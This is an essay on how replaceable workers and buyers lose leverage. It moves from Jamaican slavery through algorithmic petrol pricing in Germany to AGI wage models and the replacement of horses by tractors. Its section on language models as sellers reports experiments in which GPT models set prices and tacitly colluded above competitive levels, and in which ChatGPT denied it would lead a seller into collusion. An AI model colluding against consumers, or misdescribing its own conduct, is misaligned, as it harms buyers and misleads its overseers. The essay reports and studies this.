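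In an invented example, buying an enslaved adult costs £50, about the average price in the 1770s. Keeping a child costs £3 a year until the age of fourteen, each birth costs the owner £10 of the mother's work, and one child in three lives to fourteen. Raising a worker then costs £72, made up of £42 in keep and £30 for three births, without counting the keep of the children who died. If two children in three survived, the cost would still be £57. The owner would also have to wait fourteen years for the work, which is another reason to buy.

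Some overseers, the white managers who ran the estates, seem to have reasoned like this. Henry Coor, a millwright in Jamaica for fifteen years, told a British inquiry that he had often heard overseers say they would rather the children died than lived. On the Worthy Park estate, 43 children were born and 74 people died between 1783 and 1791. The owner then bought 144 people in 1792, during a boom in sugar and coffee prices, and more the next year. From 1792 to 1796, 48 children were born and 137 people died, and almost a quarter of the new arrivals died within three years, but the estate ended the boom with more workers than it had at the start.

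Planters needed workers, but they rarely needed any particular worker, and workers get much protection only when they are hard to replace. In Jamaica, planters replaced workers with other captives. A bus company that can hire a new driver tomorrow can also treat each of its drivers fairly badly, and bargaining theory formally shows that a supplier who is easy to replace gets little from a deal. A machine that can do the work could weaken a worker's position in the same way.

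Historians' estimates differ on whether treatment improved as captives became more expensive in the second half of the eighteenth century, as it should have if the cost of replacement were all that mattered. By Sheridan's rough calculation, Jamaica's enslaved population would have shrunk without imports by 3.5% a year in the second quarter of the century, 2.7% in the third and 2.0% in the fourth. Burnard's figures for Jamaica rise instead, from 2.5% a year in 1726–50 to 3.4% in 1751–75. He argues that planters facing lower sugar prices and higher labour costs drove people harder, and that sugar output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810. When workers are expensive, an owner can try to keep them alive and working longer or to get more out of each of them every year, and the second pays sooner.

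High replacement cost also fails to protect a worker if the person giving the orders doesn't pay it. In 1780 Caesar, an enslaved driver, or work-gang foreman, on the Rozelle estate in Jamaica, sent a letter to his owner in Scotland. Caesar owned horses, silver knives and wine glasses. After a quarrel over his authority, the overseer had him flogged repeatedly, took away the land where he grew food, burned down his house and sent him to work in the fields. Caesar ran away. The overseer had destroyed much of the value of a skilled man, but the owner, who ignored the letter, bore the loss.

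### What changed when the slave trade ended

In 1807 Parliament banned British ships from carrying captives from Africa, so planters in Jamaica could no longer legally replace workers who died with new captives from abroad. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, expected every prudent owner would now have to make the survival of his workers his main concern. James Stephen, another abolitionist, came to think that owners would not give up income now to have more workers later, because better treatment meant less work, especially from women, and more spending on food and care.

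The numbers at first look better for Stephen. The historian B. W. Higman puts the enslaved population of the British Caribbean at 775,000 in 1807 and 665,000 in 1834. He also used the registers that colonies began to keep after 1815 to calculate births minus deaths, which Sheridan reprints:

| Colony | Births minus deaths per 1,000 people a year, early count | Late count |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados | +3.4 (1817–20) | +10.1 (1829–32) |
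| Jamaica | −0.7 (1817–20) | −4.8 (1829–32) |
| Demerara | −9.4 (1817–20) | −13.5 (1829–32) |
| Trinidad | −18.3 (1816–19) | −7.5 (1825–28) |

The registers missed many babies who died soon after birth, but each omission leaves out one birth and one death, so the difference between recorded births and deaths is probably about right.

Some historians think Jamaica's growing deficit shows that owners treated slaves worse as sugar prices fell and they expected to lose their slaves soon. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, disagrees. He separated people born in Africa from those born on the island and found that the deficit came mainly from the Africans, who were aging with no younger arrivals to replace them. By the late 1820s, people born in Jamaica were having enough children to maintain their numbers. Infants and young children were also surviving at considerably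 higher rates, although they wouldn't be useful to an owner for years.

Ward's result is the best evidence that making workers harder to replace gave them some protection. The change took about twenty years to appear, and part of it may have come about because people born on the island had already survived its diseases as children. But the gain in infant survival is harder to explain without some extra care. Before 1807 an owner could treat a baby as a cost, but afterwards babies were the only legal source of new labour for the island as a whole.

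Owners did try to raise the number of births. Lord Penrhyn's agent paid a midwife 6 shillings and 8 pence for each baby that reached one month, and half as much to the mother. Jamaican law excused a woman with six living children from hard labour. Some of these measures began before the 1807 ban on the slave trade, while abolitionists were already embarrassing the planters, so the ban doesn't fully explain them.

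Historians still dispute how much daily life improved. Ward (2018), in *The amelioration of British West Indian slavery*, notes that until about 1970 most historians believed conditions had improved significantly, but later research has challenged this. His earlier book, *British West Indian Slavery, 1750-1834*, argues that the planters' measures considerably raised living standards. Lucille Mathurin Mair, whom Sheridan quotes, found no improvement for women and thought their condition may have worsened. Fewer men were available, and they held most of the skilled jobs, so more of the digging fell to women. On York plantation in Jamaica, women were 55% of field workers in 1778 and 63% in 1829.

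The cost of replacing enslaved people doesn't explain differences in death rates within one colony either. In Grenada in 1817, no owner could buy people from Africa, but the death rate was about 19 per thousand on holdings of 11 to 50 people and 39 per thousand on holdings of 201 to 300, a size that suited sugar. The profit an owner could make by overworking people seems to have mattered as well as the cost of losing them.

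### Why the enslaved population of the United States grew

The United States received about 6% of the Africans who arrived in the Americas, but by 1825 it held about a quarter of the enslaved people there. Richard Dunn's *A Tale of Two Plantations* (2014) compares Jamaica with Virginia. Virginia imported about 101,000 captives before it banned further imports in 1778, and by 1807 it had 380,000 enslaved people. Jamaica had 355,000, although it had imported several times as many captives as Virginia.

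Most of the difference was in births. Around 1830 there were about 50 births a year per thousand enslaved people in the United States and 23 in Jamaica, while death rates were similar. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, reports that as many as a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless at emancipation, compared with a tenth in the United States. He mainly blames poor food and the work of growing sugar, which made the effects of disease worse. Enslaved women in the Caribbean also breastfed for about two years, rather than one as in the United States, which delayed the next pregnancy.

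Enslaved women sometimes deliberately refused to help planters raise a new generation of workers. John Baillie, a Jamaican planter, offered mothers two dollars to wean a child at twelve months, and none took it between 1808 and 1832. Sabrina Park, on trial for the murder of her baby, told the court that she had worked enough for her master and would not raise a child to work for white people. Sheridan gives such refusals a lot of weight, and they would have given women leverage, since the estates needed children after 1807. But it is hard to tell women who refused to have children from those whom hunger and overwork had made infertile, and planters had a motive to blame the women.

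The American case weakens the idea that a ban on imports made the difference. The enslaved population there began to grow in the early eighteenth century, when owners could still buy captives from Africa. Virginian owners weren't obviously kinder or more dependent on their workers than Jamaican ones, but tobacco was less punishing to grow than sugar.

Natural population growth is also a low standard of protection. On the Mount Airy plantation in Virginia, there were 247 births and 128 deaths between 1809 and 1828, but the number of people there fell slightly because about 177 had to move to another plantation. The owner had an interest in children surviving, but not in their growing up near their parents.

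### Slow work, flight and revolt

Nobody asked enslaved people for their consent, but they could still withhold effort. A planter's manual from Barbados in the 1670s warned that many would slip away from their work unless somebody watched them carefully. Burnard describes the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in Jamaica who flogged most of the men on his estate at least once in 1756. There was a drought that year, food was short, and more people ran away, usually briefly, than in any other year he worked there. He also rewarded cooperation with money and time off.

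Some runaways left for good. Communities of them, called Maroons, lived in Jamaica's mountains and fought off the colonial forces until 1739, when the government signed a treaty recognising their autonomy. In return, they agreed to capture other runaways. The Maroons were too hard to defeat, and they used that leverage to benefit themselves while harming people still on the estates.

Revolt was far more dangerous. A rising in Jamaica in 1760 killed about 60 white people, and the authorities killed about 500 rebels in battle or by execution, but slavery continued. In 1791 a rising began in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Its people freed themselves and by 1803 had defeated Napoleon's army. But Saint-Domingue had produced as much as all the British Caribbean colonies together, so its collapse made captives more profitable in Jamaica and caused the boom in which Worthy Park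 bought so many people. Jamaica imported 23,018 captives in 1793, more than in any other year.

The last big revolt in Jamaica began on 27 December 1831, and Baptist converts were prominent in it. Rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, and the army and militia reportedly killed around 500 people. Ward finds little sign that worsening treatment caused the revolt, since the runaway rate had been steady through the 1820s and was usually below average on the estates that later rebelled. He thinks news from Britain mattered more. Campaigners there had begun to demand immediate emancipation, and enslaved people in Jamaica got the impression that they could now claim their freedom.

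Parliament voted to abolish colonial slavery in 1833. Ward says the revolt brought about the vote because Parliament wanted to prevent more disorder, but he also calls abolition the triumph of a public campaign that began in the 1780s. The comparison with 1760 supports crediting both. The earlier revolt also caused heavy losses, but almost nobody in Britain was proposing to end slavery then, so the government paid for repression. By 1832 the rebels had allies among British voters, who depended on them for nothing except perhaps cheap sugar.

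### Buyers, owners and the enslaved

The sugar market served many people well. Slave plantations turned sugar from a luxury for people like Elizabeth I into an everyday food. White people in the British West Indies were on average more than ten times as wealthy as white people in the other British American colonies. Kulveit and colleagues judge a system by what people want. By that standard, a system could score well by serving buyers and owners, who had the money and the votes, while killing the people who did the work. So anyone who claims that markets stay tied to "human interests" has to say which humans they mean. Enslaved people's wants counted only when an owner profited from meeting them, or when the enslaved could make him suffer for ignoring them.

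Shared human nature did little to protect workers whose consent was not needed. Thistlewood knew what hunger was, but he still punished people for eating the cane they were growing. The planter and historian Edward Long speculated that Africans were a different species, a belief that may have suited him as a slave owner.

Even abolition put the owners first. The full title of the 1833 Act, cited in the Bank of England working paper *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, includes among the Act's purposes compensation for "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". *A Mighty Experiment*, Griffith-Hughes's (2003) study of Jamaica, puts the planters' compensation at £6 million. The government gave the freed people no compensation and required them to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years before they could leave.

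## Pricing software at German petrol stations

German drivers can protect themselves by taking their money to another seller, as the people who bought sugar could and the people who grew it could not. But since about 2017, software has set the price at many German petrol stations, and economists have measured how drivers fared after the change.

### Which stations had the software

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change "in real time" to a public office, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. The authorities were worried about high prices and about stations acting together to keep them high. Websites, apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers, who can look for the cheapest station nearby.

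Stations often change their prices several times a day, so there is a market for software that does it well. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many German stations adopted. Developers say their programs choose a price based on a station's sales and costs, its rivals' prices and the state of the market, then adjust it based on what the station sold. They also say most customers let the program run without intervening. The reporting rule gives such a program an up-to-date record of every rival's prices, so it helps the program at least as much as it helps a driver.

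Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, made the first study of how software like this affected competition in a real market. No public record shows which stations use it, so they looked for its traces in the prices. Two of the authors describe the method in a summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023). They tracked four things at each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
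- how fast it responded when a rival changed its price
- how strongly its price responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price responded to local weather

For each of the four measures, a statistical test found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station might go from four price changes a day to nine and, in the same month, start responding to its rivals in minutes instead of hours. Either change alone could have another cause, but the two together suggest new software. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of their changes in behaviour came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were starting to advertise these products in Germany.

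Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. A good manager might buy the software and also run a more profitable station, or a manager might buy it because a new rival was reducing profits. Economists address this with an instrument, something that affects the result only by making adoption more likely. Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office may help its stations pay for new technology. The instrument would fail if head offices changed something else at the same time, such as their general approach to pricing. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also used the quality of local broadband, which no oil company controls, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

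### What happened to margins

A station's margin is the gap between what it charges for a litre and what it pays for it. Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov, but the average hides a pattern. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. There the rise was almost 40% compared with places where none did. (The figure is less settled than it looks: MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, puts it at 30%.)

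According to the 2021 version, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank, in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software.

The pattern of margin increases matters more than their size. Margins rose where all the competing stations used the software, which suggests that it weakened the competition between them. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors. The 2021 version even found that the highest prices at those stations fell slightly. If the software had helped stations outcompete a rival, a station that adopted it alone should have gained.

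Still, Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and they must have got some wrong. They also couldn't see whether two neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If two neighbours had, the supplier could have been pooling their data and steering both prices, which would be closer to an ordinary cartel.

### How two sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

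In a hypothetical village, two petrol stations each pay €1.40 for a litre and together sell 10,000 litres a day. Drivers would go to the next town if the price rose above €1.52. If both stations charge €1.52, each sells 5,000 litres at a margin of 12 cents and earns €600 a day.

One station cuts its price to €1.50 and its sales rise to 7,000 litres. It earns €700 a day, €100 more than before, until the other station matches the price. Then each sells 5,000 litres again at a margin of 10 cents and earns €500.

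If the rival's manager takes a week to notice, the cut brings in an extra €700 before the price war starts. The rival has the same incentive, so the price falls in steps of two cents until it reaches €1.46. At that point a further cut would bring in €280 a day rather than €300, even if nobody responded.

When a program checks prices every five minutes, the cut brings in only about 35 cents before the other station matches it. After that, the first station loses €100 a day until both prices go back up. A program that tries this a few times and records its profits will stop cutting. The other program learns the same thing, and both stations stay at €1.52.

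Economists call this tacit collusion: sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects a cut to provoke a response. The German prices fit this fairly well. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a rise. In the 2021 version, margins started to climb only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But matching was not new, since Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015.

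### The simulation behind the worry

Much of the concern goes back to a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two sellers in a simulated market and gave each one a simple learning program of a type called Q-learning. Each program could choose between 15 prices and could remember only the two prices from the period before. It kept a table with a score for each price it might charge after each pair of previous prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After every period it revised one of them:

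new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score available next)

The number α, 0.15 in their main example, sets how fast new experience replaces old. The number δ, 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest score but sometimes picked one at random, and did so less often over time. The last term of the formula lets a program learn not to undercut. If a price cut brings a good profit now but leads to a price war, the best score available next is low, and that lowers the score of the cut.

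The programs ended up earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over two competing sellers. So if a seller would earn €100 under competition and €200 under monopoly, a program would have earned between €170 and €190.

High prices alone might mean only that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78 for something that cost 1 to make, when competing sellers would have charged about 1.47. After the forced cut, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The program that made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profits. When the researchers made the programs give future profits much less weight, most of the extra profit disappeared, as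 it should if the prospect of a response to price cuts had kept prices high.

With three sellers, the programs still got 64% of the extra profit, and with four they got 56%. People seem to be worse at colluding. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of laboratory experiments in which tacit collusion was frequent between two human sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more. However, some later experiments found that people did about as well as the programs.

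The simulated programs learned slowly, which is an acknowledged weakness of the simulation. With middling settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or eight years at five minutes per period, whereas German margins moved within about a year. Commercial programs start from a station's past data, so they may learn faster, but nobody outside the suppliers knows whether they learn the way the simulated ones do.

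### Language models as sellers

Large language models don't need this long training, because they have already learned from a vast amount of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in nearly the same simulated market, for 300 periods at a time. Each model received past prices, its own sales and plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the models could communicate only through their prices.

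Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the model's instructions made a large difference. One version included a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". Another included a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher with the first version, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

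The models also wrote notes to themselves between periods, and Fish and colleagues used these notes to test why the models kept prices up. They went back to an early point in a run, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The new price was higher by about 5% of a monopolist's markup on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore had only a modest effect on prices, and much of the behaviour remains unexplained.

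A merchant might have reason to choose the more aggressive instructions, because when Fish and colleagues set the two versions against each other, the seller readier to undercut made more money. That choice could weaken the effect in a real market, although both sellers still charged more than competitive prices. Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and it still priced above the competitive level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models sold several goods, chose how much of each to supply, and divided the market between them.

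These simulated markets are small, with two or so sellers and no new entrants, so the size of the effect may differ in real markets. But Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

### AI agents as buyers

Buyers can have AI agents too. An agent could ask every caterer in town detailed questions, while a person would give up after a few. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) argues that easier and more informative search of this kind helps people find good options and avoid bad matches. Researchers have begun to build markets where they can test this. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for diners deal with agents acting for restaurants.

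So far, AI agents have shopped in odd ways. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) put them in a mock online shop and found that different models favoured different products, and that they sometimes concentrated on just a few. When another AI agent made small changes to a seller's product description to suit these preferences, the seller could gain a lot of market share, even though the customers' own preferences had not changed. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) adds that most research on these agents tests whether they stick to explicit limits such as a budget, which is the easy part of shopping for somebody else.

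Better buying agents wouldn't necessarily have helped German drivers, who could already see every price on a phone. Suppose every driver in the invented village had an agent that chose the cheapest pump. A station that cut its price to €1.50 would sell all 10,000 litres and earn €1,000 a day, €400 more than before. But if the other station matched the cut after five minutes, the first would earn only about €1.40 extra in that time. Agents that search for the cheapest seller do little good if no seller has a reason to undercut the others.

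### A transfer between people, with less leverage for drivers

On one reading, the software did not change the tie between this market and human interests. People owned the stations and people bought the petrol. The owners used the software to increase their profit, and any of them could have switched it off. A petrol station is worthless without drivers, unlike a mine and a steelworks that trade only with each other. The extra €2 a tank went from drivers to owners, some of whom are pension savers who also drive. As with sugar, whether this transfer was bad for human interests depends on whose interests count.

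But the drivers also lost some leverage. Although the stations together needed them as much as ever, a driver could achieve less by going across the road, because the station there now charged the same high price. Drivers, like the customers of a café, are protected less by being needed than by sellers acting separately. Software weakened that protection without replacing any buyers.

Clark and Ershov note that margins rose about as much as they did in other studies of coordination between petrol stations, including studies of price-fixing by people. Station managers would probably have liked higher margins all along, but they were slow to notice price cuts and found it hard to coordinate without talking. So the limitations of human staff were drivers' main protection, and software without those limitations removed it while doing what its owner wanted. This is a small example of what Kulveit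 and colleagues describe, in which no AI system disobeys anyone. It is reversible, since drivers can vote for a government that changes the rules.

### What competition law can reach

In most countries it is illegal for competitors to agree on prices, even if they use software to carry out the agreement. But tacit collusion involves no agreement, and Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a station that decides on its own to adopt pricing software breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, even if its prices go up as a result. Courts look for communication between competitors, because it is hard to prove collusion from prices alone.

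The main American cases have involved shared software. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose program recommends rents, claiming that the program let landlords coordinate. The US Justice Department sued in 2024, and the settlement it proposed the next year restricts RealPage's use of landlords' private data. This approach wouldn't apply to two German stations that bought different programs and fed them only public prices.

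Since November 2023, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously failing, even if no company has broken the law. In 2018, the country's Monopolies Commission suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, as it since has in the petrol study, companies accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to it.

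Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who can't rerun a manager's decisions but can demand a copy of a program and test how it responds to a price cut. Such testing is easier with a simple program than with a language model, whose behaviour can shift with a phrase in its instructions. Asking the model doesn't help much either. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

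In a May 2026 speech, Justice Department official Daniel Glad warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That puts pressure on companies to find out how their software works. But a station owner who investigated carefully and found only that the program responds very quickly to price cuts might not have broken any law.

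## Wages when machines can do every job

German drivers paid more for petrol after stations began using pricing software, but most of them still had wages to pay with. If a bakery replaced its staff with machines, it might sell the same bread for less, but the bakers would have less to spend, and shops would stock fewer of the things bakers like. One bakery doing this would have little effect because its bakers could find other jobs, but the effect would be larger if machines could do those jobs too.

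Kulveit and colleagues base their figures for US consumer spending and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, on data published by 2024. The labour share depends on how statisticians split self-employed people's income between pay and profit, and some official series show it falling since about 2000. Consumers can spend more than workers earn because they also spend pensions, dividends and loans.

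The labour share also doesn't measure how well workers live. If the economy grew tenfold while wages doubled, the labour share would fall from 60% to 12%. Workers would be twice as rich, but their spending would have much less effect on what firms produce.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task people can. It divides work into very small tasks, such as adding up figures or reading the expression on a student's face. Machines can do tasks that need less than a certain amount of computation, and that limit rises every year. Output needs some of every task, so a lecturer can't make up for having no time for questions by preparing more slides.

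Automation has two opposing effects on wages. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the tasks that limit production, which makes each worker more valuable. But the same number of people then share fewer tasks, which reduces each worker's value. The gain is larger at first, but the loss eventually exceeds it.

For example, imagine a million workers and four million machines, where a machine does as much as a worker at any task it can do at all. If *a* is the share of tasks that machines can do, and a worker with no machines produces 1, then output per worker is

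output = 1 ÷ (*a*² ÷ 4 + (1 − *a*)²)

This assumes that tasks depend on each other as strongly as in Korinek and Suh's simulations (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). It holds until *a* reaches 80%, after which output stays at 5.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
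| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

The wage more than doubles and then falls back to where it started, although output never falls. It reaches that level while a fifth of the tasks still need a person. By then people are no longer scarce compared with machines, so a worker earns the same as a machine. One of Korinek and Suh's own examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that depend on each other more strongly. In that example, the wage rises until machines can do about 80% of the tasks and then drops by about 85%.

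More machines can hold the wage up for a time. With eight million machines, the wage at 80% automation would be about 2.8. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek's summary, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), adds that wages can fall even without full automation if automation moves fast enough. Once machines can do everything, the wage in my example is 1 whether there are four million machines or four billion.

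The wage measures what one more worker adds to output, not what would be lost if every worker stopped. Suppose machines can do 90% of the tasks. The wage is already down to 1, and a strike by half the workers would cut output by only 10%. But a strike by all of them would cut it to nothing, because nobody would do the remaining tasks. So people could be badly paid and still have enormous leverage if nearly all of them acted together. Once machines can do every task, a strike by everyone cuts output by only 20%, or 1% if there are 99 machines for each worker.

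Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages rise with it, much as they have for a century. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while the economy goes on to grow at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse here too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

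These results depend on what else is scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral, wages in the slowest scenario peak after about ten years and eventually fall to what capital earns, even though some tasks always need people. Wages are higher if AI speeds up invention, because better technology makes both people and machines more productive. They are also higher if a society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or slows automation down, though slower automation reduces output by a growing amount over time.

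### A ceiling on the wage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that computing can do any kind of work at some finite cost and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so computing eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because they do it too cheaply to justify using computing.

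In either kind of work, an employer won't pay a person more than the computing for the same work would cost. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and the computing to replace an hour of her work costs $120 this year and halves in price every year. Her pay needn't change until the computing costs less than $30, which happens in three years, when it costs $15. A year later it costs $7.50, which is then the most she can earn per hour from bookkeeping. She will take home a little less, because employers pay social security contributions on wages but not on software. She could move to work that is harder to replace, but the cost of computing would limit her pay there too.

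Whether she is poorer depends on prices. If everything she buys also costs a sixteenth of what it did, the things she used to buy with an hour's pay now cost $1.88, and her $7.50 buys four times as much as before. But suppose half of her spending went on rent, food and heating, which need land and energy, and only the other half became cheaper. Then the things she used to buy with an hour's pay cost about $15.94, and an hour's work buys less than half of them.

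Restrepo shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI if human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as before, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh is compatible with this limit, because the wage in the table falls only to what a worker could produce alone.

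The guarantee covers only the total, so particular workers can lose, and they may lose suddenly if their work had escaped automation for lack of an algorithm and somebody finds one. The guarantee is also weaker because a real zone without AGI would need land, tractors and power stations, and would have to outbid the rest of the economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and the income from other scarce resources would still rise when added together, though a tenant would get none of the income from land.

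He is much less reassuring about the labour share. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹, the equivalent of between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. If computing power stayed at that level, people would still supply nearly all the thinking. But he also cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, and wages could then be higher than today's while the labour share was practically zero.

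Restrepo's title comes from his comparison of today's economy, which would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, with the AGI world, where "we would not be missed". The comparison bears on the dependence reply because a positive wage shows that somebody finds a person's work useful, but not that the economy depends on it.

### Comparative advantage and the price of energy

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) is more optimistic. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have good jobs because of comparative advantage. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from deals.

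In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing as a doctor would give up $1,000, so the human sees the patient, the computing does the engineering, and the total value is $2,200. The argument works only if something limits computing that doesn't also limit people. If there were enough computing for all the engineering and doctoring anyone wanted, nobody would need the human doctor.

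Smith argues that there is never enough computing, because a richer society always finds more uses for it, so the value lost by taking it away from its best use rises without limit. Restrepo's model differs on exactly this point. In it, the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level as the supply grows, and so does the ceiling on each wage. I find Restrepo's version easier to believe over the long run, because the value can keep rising only if people never run out of new and better uses. But either could be right for a few decades, and Smith is right that a wage needn't fall to zero just because a machine does the job better.

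Comparative advantage also leaves out how much a job pays. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that some human work can stay valuable while wages collapse and most of the gains go to the owners of capital. The best job for a person may also keep changing. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine and people returning to it ten years later, after the medical schools have declined. Kulveit and colleagues think people and firms will stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over, which would speed up the shift to machines.

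Smith gives one important exception himself. People don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy, and so does AI. Say a person earns $100 a day and needs 30 kilowatt-hours a day for food, heating and other needs. At 10 cents each, the energy costs $3. If data centres can turn a kilowatt-hour into $5 of value after paying for their chips, they will pay up to $5 for it, and at that price the person's energy costs $150 a day. The person works as well and earns as much as before, but can no longer afford to live. Steve Newman, replying to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, thinks the whole theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI, and competition for resources such as energy is a good example.

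Smith doubts that it will come to this. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chips may run short long before energy does. He also expects most governments to step in if people's lives are at stake. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026, he put more weight on the exception and called for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

His historical examples are less comforting than he suggests. He mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and is thought to have been made worse by cash crops grown for rich buyers far away. He also says that societies seem not to let a few people own everything while everyone else dies, but India's government at the time didn't answer to the people who were starving.

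Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing will stay scarce compared with human labour. It reasons that chip features are approaching the size of atoms, which leaves room for only about a 140-fold improvement in density, and that data centres need land, capital and electricity. But 140 is a ratio of two lengths, so the gain in transistors per area could be much larger, and people can also build more chips. The need for land and electricity is a poor reason for optimism about wages anyway, because people need them too.

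### Horses after the tractor

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but tractors still replaced them. In 1910 there were more than 24 million horses and mules on American farms, three or four for the average farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. Farms had depended on them for most of their power. Manufacturers had sold tractors since 1902, but the early ones weighed over ten tons, and even the small ones that followed couldn't weed a field of growing corn without crushing the crop.

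So for a while horses and machines worked side by side. Ford brought out the Model T car in 1908 and eventually sold 15 million of them, but Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* notes that the number of horses didn't fall immediately. Farms had almost 26 million in 1920. Then Ford cut the price of its small tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, and in 1925 International Harvester released a tractor that sat high enough off the ground to weed growing crops.

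J. J. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), written for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that the number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940. By 1958 it was below 3.4 million, 87% lower than in 1920. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to 4.69 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

Farmers switched to tractors even though horses could pull a plough as well as ever. Horses ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow, and a 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules could halve the operating cost of some jobs. Once horses' work was worth less than the cost of keeping them, farmers stopped replacing them, and many sold the ones they had. In 1940 about 6% of the horses and mules that left farms were slaughtered for animal food, and in 1956 about 49% were, mostly to feed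 dogs and cats.

In 1956, about 15% of the horses and mules still on farms did no work or were only ridden. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people now keep far fewer horses than before the car, and largely for entertainment. The remaining horses may well live better than plough horses did, but only because people like them.

The economy as a whole gained when tractors replaced horses. White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955 without the tractor. Food became cheaper, and millions of farm workers moved to other jobs. The economy served human interests without needing horses because people owned the horses, the tractors and the land.

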